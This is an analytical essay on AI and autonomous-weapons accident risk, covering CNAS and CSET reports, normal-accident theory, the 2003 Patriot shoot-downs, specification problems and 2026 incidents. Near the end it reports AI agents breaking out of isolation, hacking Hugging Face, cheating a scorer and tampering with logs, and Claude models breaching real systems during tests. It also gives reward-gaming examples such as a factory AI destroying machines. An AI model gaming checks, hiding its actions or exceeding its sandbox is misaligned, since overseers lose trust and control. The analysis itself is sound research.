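Dafoe's agenda was about AI that nobody had built yet, but two reports from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, started from past failures of dangerous technologies. Both authors had worked at the Pentagon.

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, worked on policy for unmanned systems in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 2008 to 2013. According to a speaker's biography from The New York Times (*Paul Scharre*), he led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) studied weapons that would choose and attack targets on their own. He set law and ethics aside, assumed the weapons would usually work, and asked what would happen when they didn't.

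Richard Danzig's *Technology Roulette* (CNAS, 2018) covers synthetic biology as well as AI and autonomous systems. Danzig was Secretary of the Navy from 1998 to 2001 and had reviewed the draft of the Belfer study. Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with global catastrophes, supported the report and then recommended another $400,352 so that Danzig could take its ideas to officials in the United States and abroad.

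### Normal accidents

Scharre took his main theory from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system affect each other in more ways than its designers can foresee. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next too fast for anyone to step in. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal accidents". They may be rare, but over a long enough period they will happen.

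The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. The reactor shut itself down, as it should have, but the core was still hot. A relief valve opened to let off steam and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The control room had some 2,000 alarms, and the operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one.

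A rival group of researchers studied organisations that run dangerous technology for years with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These "high-reliability organisations" expect failure, train constantly and learn from near misses. Scharre's military example was the submarine safety programme that also appears in the Belfer study. He doubted that every armed force with autonomous weapons could copy it.

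Perrow agreed with the high-reliability researchers that good management makes accidents rarer, and they did not promise that it would prevent them all. Their disagreement matters most when even one accident would be intolerable. In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons and found so many close calls that he sided mostly with Perrow.

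### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks targets by radar and fires missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado, and both of its crew died. Three safeguards failed in turn:

1. The battery's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.
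2. The identification system, which lets friendly aircraft answer a radar's challenge, did not work.
3. The battery needed a human's approval to fire. The operator believed the software and gave it.

A day later a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar. Nobody died. After the Tornado was lost, the Army kept its batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing, but on 2 April there was a second shoot-down:

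1. A battery detected a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference.
2. The operator switched the battery from standby to "ready" to prepare a response.
3. The battery was still in automatic mode, which the operator had forgotten or never knew, so it fired at once.
4. The missile hit a Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators could not say why, but its seeker may have picked up the nearest aircraft.

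The second case fits Perrow's theory well, because nobody had foreseen the combination and one routine command undid the Army's new precaution. The first fits less well, because the Army had plenty of warning. The identification system had performed badly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. An Army investigation also criticised the operators' culture of "trusting the system without question". Better engineering and training could have dealt with both problems.

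The political scientist Jeffrey Ding took this further in *Machine Failing* (2024), arguing that studies of military accidents had paid too much attention to the dispute between the two theories. In his cases, procurement officials and contractors had made decisions about software that made its users likely to fail. If he is right, the Pentagon can prevent many accidents by changing how it buys software.

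Two mistakes in 11 engagements is an error rate of 18 per cent, which Army investigators called unacceptable. But 60 batteries were watching the sky while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the number of times a battery could have mistaken a friend for an enemy was in the millions. If it was two million, the batteries made the fatal mistake once in a million chances. Scharre used these figures to show how a test result can mislead. Over two million encounters, a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a friend each time would hit about 200, though an official might think those odds fairly safe.

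### Many copies of one mistake

Scharre measured a system's "damage potential" by how much harm it could do before a person corrected it. To show how much this depends on human control, he compared four weapons, two real and two hypothetical, that could all use the same software for finding enemy radars.

| Weapon | What the human decides | Time to search | If the software mistakes a friendly radar for an enemy one |
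|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | To fire at a particular radar | About four and a half minutes | One wrong hit, after which the operator can stop firing |
| Drone that asks permission (hypothetical) | To approve each target | Hours | One wrong hit, after which the controller can stop approving |
| Harpy, which circles until it finds a radar | To search an area | Over two and a half hours | One wrong hit for each Harpy in the air, and recall may be impossible |
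| Fully autonomous drone (hypothetical) | To search an area | 8 to 24 hours | Wrong hits until the missiles run out |

The danger is greater when an armed force has many copies of the same weapon. Suppose that each of 1,000 soldiers has a 1 per cent chance of firing on their own side on a given day. If their mistakes are independent, about ten will do so that day, and the chance that all 1,000 will is practically zero. Now suppose that 1,000 weapons run identical software, with a flaw that makes them fire on their own side in conditions that occur on 1 per cent of days. The average is still ten a day, but all 1,000 weapons fail together, about once every 100 days.

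Real weapons would rarely all fail at once, because they would not all meet the same conditions at the same time. But an enemy who found a flaw would try to trigger it everywhere at once, and simultaneous failures can also happen without an enemy. Scharre described eight F-22 fighters that lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific.

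Scharre proposed keeping a human in the loop to approve each attack, so that one error does not lead straight to the next. The Patriot operators made mistakes, but they also stopped their batteries from shooting down more aircraft. He admired an American system for defending bases against rockets and mortars, in which the software marks out no-fire zones around friendly aircraft and a person then confirms each target. He added that this works only if the armed forces train operators to question the machine.

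### Danzig's case against relying on superiority

Danzig had less faith in human operators. He judged that keeping humans in the loop was "of little and declining benefit", because commanders and pilots now get most of their information from computers. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), based partly on an interview with Danzig, gives an example in which software wrongly attributes a North Korean attack on the American electricity grid to Russia, and a human then decides whether to retaliate against the wrong country.

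Danzig and Scharre were mostly thinking of different systems. A person can stop a weapon after one visible mistake, but will find it much harder to check a warning when all the evidence comes from the same software. In 1983, a Soviet officer could dismiss a false alarm because he thought an American first strike with only five missiles made no sense.

Danzig's main argument has four steps:

1. The United States seeks better technology than its rivals largely in order to deter them.
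2. Deterrence works on people who are deciding whether to attack. It has no effect on accidents.
3. Complex, opaque new technologies will cause accidents, especially when they interact.
4. Rivals soon copy or steal them, and are likely to spend less on making them safe.

Danzig concluded that pursuing superiority would probably increase the risk of losing control of new technology. Superiority may still prevent more harm than it causes. He accepted the military's reasons for wanting it, and thought nobody could reliably estimate the added risk.

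He expected accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", meaning harm from unforeseen interactions. The danger of accidents was familiar from the nuclear age. American scientists underestimated the size of one test explosion at Bikini Atoll, and it exposed more than 600 people to radiation. Sabotage included the hacking and corrupted training data that Geist and Lohn had described.

Scharre's report has the better example of interactions between automated systems. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes, at least partly because automated trading programs were reacting to each other. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too fast. Scharre feared a "flash war" between autonomous weapons that nobody would have the authority to stop.

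Danzig used 1914 as an example of how misjudgement can also lead to disaster. Germany's mobilisation plans were so intricate that when the Kaiser asked to fight Russia alone, his generals told him it was impossible. Leaders also acted quickly because they feared the enemy would mobilise first.

These risks grow when several armed forces race at once. If each of five has a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent. The number of pairs whose systems might interact unexpectedly grows faster, from one pair with two armed forces to ten with five. One country can reduce its own 2 per cent risk, but it can't do much about the rest without help from its rivals.

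### Danzig's recommendations

Danzig's first recommendation was to plan for accidents. The American military puts enormous effort into preparing for attacks, and he wanted it to direct some of that effort to unintended harm.

The second was to design systems that fail less badly and recover more easily. He argued that this had to happen early, because poor computer network security showed how expensive it is to add safety once everybody depends on a technology. He suggested built-in off switches and more use of red teams, outsiders who look for weaknesses in a plan. One of his models for an off switch was the built-in expiry date of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet is an imperfect model, because it had spread to computers in many other countries long before that date.

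Danzig also reprinted six questions that Jason Matheny had introduced at IARPA for new research programmes. Officials had to ask how quickly a rival or a terrorist group could turn the technology into a weapon, whether the United States would regret developing it if it leaked, and how foreign intelligence might misread the programme. The other questions concerned defences, theft and red teams. Such a checklist takes little effort, and officials use it at the one point when cancelling a programme is easy.

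His third and most demanding recommendation was to help America's opponents keep control of their own systems, since an escaped pathogen or computer virus can cross borders. He listed agreed reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms and treaties. The difficulty is that making a rival's weapons safer may also make them more effective.

### Are armed forces careful enough already?

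Armed forces test their weapons, and no commander wants one that kills friendly troops. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, argued in *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018) that the usual fears ignore how armed forces use weapons, as one part of a larger process of deciding on and delivering force. It judged the risk from these commonly discussed dangers to be low. Experience gives this view some support. By 2016 at least 30 countries had defensive systems that could fire automatically under human supervision, and none had caused the mass friendly fire that Scharre feared.

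But those systems mostly protect ships, vehicles and bases, where the crew can physically switch them off, while a drone that is out of contact has no crew nearby. Testing is also limited, because an armed force would need about three million realistic trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a weapon fails less than once in a million encounters. Danzig added that no test can reproduce what an enemy will do, because the enemy is trying to do something unexpected.

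The people in charge may also misjudge the risk. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while its managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, or about 1 in 68. Competition adds to the risk. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre denied that there was an AI arms race but warned that belief in one could lead rivals to skimp on testing.

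### General AI and two kinds of lost control

Scharre's report scores very low on the five questions. Scharre mentioned general AI only in a footnote, where he wrote that it might adapt to new situations in a way existing machines could not, but could bring more serious problems. He also referred readers there to Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence.

Danzig came closer to the subject when he told Breaking Defense that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, cannot think for themselves, copy themselves or change their own code. Yet he considered error much more likely than a hostile machine, and all his recommendations would be worth following even if general AI were impossible. His summary neither defines superintelligence nor gives a date for it. In a 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he said it was a strategic mistake to wait for a "messianic" general AI when existing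 systems were already making uneven breakthroughs.

Scharre gave general AI a full chapter in his 2018 book *Army of None*, titled "Summoning the Demon" after Elon Musk's description of building advanced AI. He discussed the intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965, and reported researchers' disagreement over how seriously to take it. The policy proposals at the end of the book still concern autonomous weapons rather than general AI.

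Scharre used "loss of control" to mean any situation in which a system stops behaving as its operator intends, a definition broad enough to include a faulty thermostat. Danzig also applied the phrase to institutions. In his sense, the Pentagon loses control of a technology when a rival steals it.

Later writers on superintelligence usually use "loss of control" to mean that people can't correct a system, perhaps because it resists, and perhaps permanently. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, noted in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) that the term appeared in a Californian law and the European Union's code of practice without an agreed meaning.

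Scharre's account of how people keep control still applies to a superintelligence. People need to predict what a system will do and correct it when they are wrong. A superintelligence might make both impossible, because people could not foresee its plans and it could anticipate their attempts to stop it. But the limits on the damage are different, since the worst weapon in Scharre's report can fire only the missiles it has, and its software doesn't try to get more.

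### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, more than three years before Scharre's report. The directive's stated purpose was already to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that lead to unintended attacks. The report is therefore better evidence that the directive influenced Scharre than that he influenced the directive.

The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and rigorous checks of hardware and software. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Michael Horowitz, who was in charge of the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it left the approval requirements unchanged and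 added a working group to collect information for the reviewers. In an account published by the department, a second official called the new text "a clarification, not a major change".

The senior review may have been less strict in practice than its written rules. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review for urgent military needs, though Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

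The directive also leaves out much of what worried Danzig. Its exclusions include cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so it would not normally cover software that a commander uses to identify who launched an attack.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) said that a Pentagon memo on AI in January 2026 had apparently dropped the directive's requirement for human judgment. That may overstate the memo's effect, because the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* still described the requirement as established policy after a Senate committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill in June. The committee wanted to write the requirement into law, which would stop a future defence secretary from removing it on their own.

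Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that the president told the armed forces and security agencies in June to adopt AI faster. Tech Jacks Solutions, which writes for compliance teams, said the order reportedly gave the Pentagon about 90 days to update the directive, but could not establish whether the version in circulation resulted from the order.

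The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described deadlines for choosing a commander, creating careers in robotics and asking Congress for new powers, none of which concerns safety or testing.

### Agreements between states

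Scharre ended his report by calling for international "rules of the road" for autonomous weapons. In 2021 he and Horowitz, who later joined the Pentagon, made more specific proposals in a CNAS paper on confidence-building measures, steps that rivals take to avoid misunderstandings. One was an agreement on incidents between autonomous vehicles, modelled on the 1972 agreement that helped American and Soviet warships avoid collisions. The United States, China and Russia have not signed such an agreement.

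The political declaration on military AI, which the State Department launched in The Hague in February 2023, partly addressed these risks. States that endorse it say they will test their systems for as long as they are in use, have senior officials oversee the most serious uses, and train personnel not to trust the systems too readily, the mistake the Patriot operators made. They also say they will keep the ability to detect unintended behaviour and to switch a system off.

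That last commitment resembles Scharre's account of control, but its wording comes from the AI principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 on the advice of the Defense Innovation Board. A bill published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) has similar wording. Horowitz's move into government is a more plausible link between CNAS and the declaration than any passage in the two reports.

The declaration has no inspectors or penalties, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it. It also lacks the shared reporting and contingency plans that Danzig wanted opponents to have. In February 2026, governments met in A Coruña, Spain, to agree on further non-binding principles for military AI. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not.

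## CSET's work on AI accidents, 2019 to 2022

Scharre and Danzig wrote mainly about weapons and other military technology. In *AI Accidents* (2021), Arnold and Toner extended the same concern to hospitals, power grids and factories. They worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened in 2019 to advise officials on new technology. Their paper contains short accounts of 12 invented disasters, most of them modelled on real incidents.

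Arnold and Toner argued that a machine learning system can outperform people at a task and then fail badly when conditions change slightly, often for reasons nobody can work out. They expected companies, governments and armed forces to build machine learning into critical systems anyway, because the benefits were large, the risks were uncertain and competitors might move first.

### Three kinds of failure

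Arnold and Toner sorted failures into three kinds:

- **Robustness:** an unusual input makes the system malfunction.
- **Specification:** the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator wanted.
- **Assurance:** people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and DeepMind's safety team devised this scheme in 2018 to organise technical research. Toner and Tim Rudner, a doctoral student in computer science at Oxford, later explained it to officials in a series of briefs called *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. The series overview limited "AI safety" to technical solutions and excluded matters such as training operators. Arnold and Toner dropped that limit, and much of what they wrote about assurance concerns psychology and the design of controls.

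In their ambulance scenario, New York's hospitals use software to send patients wherever beds are free. It works very well for two months. Then, at the new year, it starts sending the whole city's emergency calls to a few hospitals in Queens, and some patients die in ambulances stuck in traffic. The dispatchers notice but don't intervene, because the software's strange decisions have always turned out well before.

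Something similar had already happened in Britain. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann 2025), a later CSET report, described a testing company that used voice recognition to catch people sitting an English exam for somebody else. Over three years the software flagged 97 per cent of the recordings. Two staff members had to agree before a test was invalidated, but they still invalidated more than half of those flagged. The British government cancelled visas and began deportations because of these results. The 97 per cent rate was a strong sign that the software was wrong, but this is hard to see when judging one recording at a time.

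### Glare over the Bering Strait

The most alarming robustness scenario concerns an American missile-defence system, and Arnold and Toner told it in four steps:

1. The system scans huge amounts of sensor data and fires interceptors by itself when it detects a launch with high certainty, because a few seconds' delay can mean a miss.
2. Unusual weather over the Bering Strait produces a glare on the horizon.
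3. The software classifies the glare as a series of missile launches and fires.
4. China's early-warning radar picks up the interceptors, and Chinese commanders, who believe they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike.

The technical fault is "distributional shift", in which the system receives data unlike its training data. Requiring high certainty gives little protection against this, because a network can give a wrong answer with 99.3 per cent certainty, as JASON's example of an altered panda image had already shown.

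Even a very low error rate may not be low enough. If the system classifies one scene every second and wrongly detects a launch once in 100 million scenes, it would fire at nothing about once every three years, since a year has about 31.5 million seconds. Real attacks are so rare that nearly all its alarms would be false. A human check would catch some of them, but it would use up the seconds that the system was meant to save.

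Arnold and Toner had two precedents in mind. In 1983, sunlight reflecting off high clouds caused a Soviet false alarm, and in 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and killed all 290 people aboard. The last step of the scenario is the least convincing, because a few interceptors don't look much like a first strike, and a commander who reasoned as the Soviet officer did in 1983 might wait.

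### The chip factory that met its target

In the main specification scenario, a computer-chip maker installs software that accepts general goals instead of exact commands. The software runs thousands of simulations a minute to find the best way to reach a goal, then controls the plant's machines directly. Managers tell it to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line that quarter. Soon afterwards, it sends strange instructions to the factory's six lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon and cost over $100 million each. The machines overheat and melt down within minutes, and the company goes bankrupt. Investigators conclude that without chips to package, the packaging line would never start and so could never have an unplanned outage.

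*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) offers a good way to describe what went wrong, using three kinds of specification. The ideal specification is what the designer really wants, in this case a packaging line that runs smoothly in a working factory. The design specification is the goal as written down, which here was to have the fewest unplanned outages. The revealed specification is what the system actually does. Designers nearly always have to write down a simplified version of what they want, and problems arise when the best way to meet that simplified goal is a bad way to achieve what they really want.

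Some invented figures show how this happens.

| Plan | Unplanned outages | Chips packaged | Machines destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the factory as usual | 4 | 10 million | 0 |
| Stop more often for maintenance | 2 | 9.8 million | 0 |
| Overheat the lithography machines | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Schedule a shutdown for the whole quarter | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A manager reads the whole table and chooses extra maintenance. The software's goal covers only the outages column, so overheating the machines ranks above both ordinary plans. The manager can add rules, but each one closes only a loophole that somebody has thought of. If the manager forbids damage to machines, the software can schedule a shutdown, since a planned outage doesn't count. If the manager then sets a minimum output, maintenance ranks first, unless the software finds a way to record breakdowns as planned stops.

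This is a small version of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting a capable AI to pursue what people want. A weaker program would have considered only the first two plans, chosen maintenance and looked safe. The danger appears when the program is good enough to find the third. To find that plan on purpose, the factory software would have had to discover a mechanical flaw that the engineers had missed. Good behaviour in a test may therefore mean only that the system has not yet found a better way to cheat.

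The factory example differs from the larger problem in two ways. The factory software does not try to stop anyone from correcting it, while a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal might. The damage also ends at the factory, so other companies can learn from the disaster, whereas a superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from the mistake.

The idea was plausible in 2021. One of the examples Arnold and Toner drew on was a hobbyist's program for playing Nintendo games, which paused Tetris forever when it was about to lose. Rudner and Toner described a boat in a racing game that circled a harbour collecting points, repeatedly setting itself on fire, and never finished the race. They also described a dolphin in Mississippi whose handler rewarded it with fish for bringing in litter. The dolphin hid the litter and tore off small pieces to earn more fish.

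Rudner and Toner thought engineers would usually catch faults as crude as these before release, and worried more about subtle ones. Amazon's program for rating job applicants, for instance, learned from the CVs of people the company had already hired, most of them men, and came to mark down CVs that mentioned a women's chess club.

They discussed three ways to convey what people want to an AI system. A system can imitate a person, though only in tasks that people can do. It can learn from people's judgments of its work, as when a simulated robot learned a backflip from hundreds of comparisons between pairs of videos. It can also treat its stated goal as evidence about what is good rather than as definitive, which makes it more cautious in unfamiliar situations. None of the three guaranteed good behaviour. Companies later used the second to train chatbots.

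### Five risk factors and four recommendations

Arnold and Toner expected severe accidents to be more likely under five conditions. The first was competition, which encourages organisations to release faulty systems and to skimp on testing and training. Their example was the Boeing 737 MAX, which does not use machine learning. Boeing rushed its development to compete with an Airbus model, and two of the aircraft crashed, killing hundreds of people.

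Their second factor was complexity, which they took from Perrow's theory of normal accidents. Their third was speed, which leaves people too little time to step in. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 28 metres in a second, and Hoffmann cited federal crash investigations that found many cases where driver-assistance software handed control back less than a second before impact.

The other two factors were untrained or distracted users and the use of one model in many places. Scharre had raised the second problem about identical weapons.

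They made four recommendations to American policymakers:

- Help companies and agencies share information about accidents and near misses, perhaps by making some reports compulsory.
- Spend more on safety research.
- Develop standards and tests for safe AI, including a national testbed where developers could try out their systems.
- Work with other countries, possibly including China, which faces the same risks.

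The list suits the first two kinds of failure best. A testbed can expose a detector that fails on dark skin or a badly chosen goal, but it is less likely to show how a tired dispatcher will behave after two months of good results.

### Superintelligence and the choice of audience

Both briefs score zero on the five questions because neither mentions superintelligence. The closest Arnold and Toner came was to say that an AI system might actively resist control, either by design or through a strategy learned in training. But their example was an autopilot that smooths out a pilot's sudden movements, which is a design fault.

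Both CSET briefs borrow computer scientist Stuart Russell's comparison of AI to a genie that grants exactly what people ask for. Russell's essay also warns that a highly capable decision-maker connected to the world's infrastructure could do humanity irreversible harm, but neither brief includes this warning.

Arnold and Toner considered only technology that already existed or probably soon would. They said they started there because organisations keep old software for a very long time. Airlines and federal agencies still used COBOL, a programming language from 1960, so a flawed model from 2020 might still be running decades later. This may prove true of models inside machines, but AI companies have replaced their language models every year or two.

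Their argument explains why they included existing systems, but not why they excluded later ones. They wrote that future AI might have fewer accidents, but nobody could guarantee it. Rudner and Toner went further, writing that specification problems "may begin to bite" as systems took on more complex tasks. Two months after the accidents brief came out, Toner joined the board of OpenAI, a company whose stated purpose is to build general AI, so she probably didn't think general AI was fanciful.

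The choice of audience probably explains the omission better. Rudner and Toner said they were writing for policy readers, and Arnold and Toner offered first steps for officials who had barely begun to think about AI safety. Toner also addressed such readers through National Defense magazine. In *How AI Could Go Disastrously Wrong*, Tadjdeh reported her view that the armed forces faced an especially high risk and that robustness was a top concern for them. An officer who buys missile-defence software can act on that advice immediately.

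The drawback of this choice was that someone who read only the accidents brief would have learned to fear AI mainly for its weaknesses. Rudner and Toner also concluded that machine learning would suit only narrow, tightly controlled settings until researchers found better ways to convey complex goals. This was reasonable advice but a poor forecast, since OpenAI released ChatGPT eleven months later, and by 2026 companies were letting AI agents work for hours or days on open-ended tasks.

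### Accident, misuse or structure?

Two years before the accidents brief, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* to the common division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. Remco Zwetsloot was a research fellow at Georgetown, and Dafoe had written the Oxford agenda. They argued that both categories draw attention to the last cause in a chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed, so the obvious remedies are to deter the person or hire a more careful engineer. In many situations, though, someone else in the same position would have done much the same thing. They suggested that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than who set it off.

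Their main example was the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car detected her early enough to brake, though commentators first blamed its vision software. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that frequent stops would make the car look worse than its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their division.

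Federal investigators complicated this account in their final report of November 2019. They found that the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept changing its classification of her, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was watching a television programme on a phone. The crash therefore involved specification and assurance problems as well as a badly run company.

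Zwetsloot and Dafoe's point is stronger in cases where nothing malfunctions and nobody intends harm. Geist and Lohn had warned that if AI makes hidden missiles easier to find, a government afraid of losing its own may strike first in a crisis. An accident database would not record the AI that caused this fear.

Arnold and Toner partly met this objection by listing competition first among their risk factors. Their remedies do less to address competition. Research and voluntary standards help a company that wants to be careful, but they do not help it keep up with a less careful rival. Compulsory reporting would do more because it applies to both companies.

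*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay co-written by Jess Whittlestone, defended Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea but warned against treating structural risk as a third category. Structure is a way of looking at any risk, so the Uber crash can be both an accident and a result of bad incentives. Asking what share of AI risk is structural therefore makes little sense. A better question is how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk.

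In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2023) argued that the word "accident" makes a disaster sound unforeseeable when the developers should have known better. Rohin Shah of DeepMind replied that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas the word "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, thought that the distinction between accident and misuse helped newcomers, who often assume that AI could cause a catastrophe only if somebody wanted it to.

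Shah was later the corresponding author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans for general AI. The paper splits the old category of accidents into mistakes, in which the system does not know that it is causing harm, and misalignment, in which it knowingly does something its developer did not want. Its other two categories are misuse and structural risks. Arnold and Toner's missile-defence system makes a mistake in this sense. Their factory software cannot be clearly classified, because they did not say whether it had any idea of what its managers wanted.

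### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of cybersecurity problems called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigated at OpenAI's offices.

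In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the Redwood researcher Greenblatt reported that the agents had developed a way to cheat on all the problems within four hours. They then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs. OpenAI had first thought that the agents were stealing answers, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

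The OpenAI case resembles the chip factory case, but with far more capable software. The agents pursued a high score, which was only a proxy for the honest solutions OpenAI wanted. There was also a serious failure of assurance, because OpenAI's barriers did not keep the agents apart. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were fakes, so the evidence was unreliable too.

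The agents' break-in had little to do with fragility. A fragile agent would have given up or made an obvious mess, and agents that were more reliable in unfamiliar conditions might have broken in sooner. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part, which suggests that the others could have recognised it too. Arnold and Toner had warned about many copies of one model sharing a flaw, but they did not consider copies that cooperate.

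The Claude incidents are harder to classify. Anthropic reported the first three in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and added a fourth in September. In each, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

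Part of this looks like a robustness failure, since the models acted on a false belief in a situation their instructions did not fit. People had made the original mistake. But Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. A person who fires a gun they suspect is loaded has done something worse than make a mistake. The law calls this recklessness, and Arnold and Toner's scheme has no category for it.

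Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a model took unauthorised actions on the internet. Testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration error cannot explain the case.

Assurance also failed after the event. The technology site noze reported in *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* that the September assessment contradicted the company's July explanation. Anthropic's first search of 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no further incidents. If a developer with all the records needed six weeks to revise its account, an operator watching the system run would have had little chance of understanding it.

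In both groups of incidents, the main cause was that agents capably pursued a goal beyond the limits people had intended. Fragility still matters, though. Hoffmann found that failures such as errors, malfunctions and bias were the most prominent cause of harm in the records she studied, and that harm had so far depended only weakly on how capable a system was. Many cases involved simple, single-purpose software. The 2026 incidents are a stronger warning, because the agents caused them through skills that developers are working to improve.

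### Reporting, research and standards by 2026

Governments have done much of what Arnold and Toner recommended, but several of the measures began before July 2021.

| Recommendation | Under way before July 2021 | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Share information on accidents | The AI Incident Database (November 2020) and a federal order on crash reports (June 2021) | Compulsory reports from developers of the most advanced models in the European Union and California |
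| Fund safety research | A call from Congress for research on trustworthy AI (January 2021) | A $20 million National Science Foundation programme (2023) |
| Develop standards and tests | An instruction from Congress to write a risk framework (January 2021) | The framework (2023), and software for testing models |

The AI Incident Database is a non-profit project that collects reports of harm and near misses. Arnold and Toner drew on it heavily for their scenarios. By October 2025 it held more than 1,200 incidents, including 279 added that year. Hoffmann and her colleagues at CSET classified over 200 incidents from the database in detail. This was the most direct continuation of the work on accidents. Because the database depends on press reports, it overrepresents sensational cases and misses accidents that companies don't disclose.

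Compulsory reporting could fill that gap, and in July 2021 Arnold and Toner suggested it for some AI accidents. The month before, the US road safety agency had ordered companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

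California's definition covers a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. A break-in that begins during a test and injures nobody may therefore fall outside the law, even though Arnold and Toner wanted companies to report near misses of this kind.

Research funding grew more slowly than legislation. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), Toner and Acharya used CSET's map of scientific papers to locate work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. A later CSET project estimated that safety made up about 2 per cent of AI research between 2017 and 2022. The National Science Foundation's 2023 programme directly addressed AI safety, but part of its $20 million came from Open Philanthropy, the private funder that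 had supported Danzig's report.

On standards, Arnold and Toner acknowledged that Congress had already told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a framework for managing AI risks. NIST published the voluntary framework in January 2023. The testbed proposal was more original, though CSET had already raised it with NIST in 2019. Congress authorised NIST to set up AI testbeds in 2022. NIST has also released Dioptra, free software that serves part of the same purpose by testing how well models withstand attacks.

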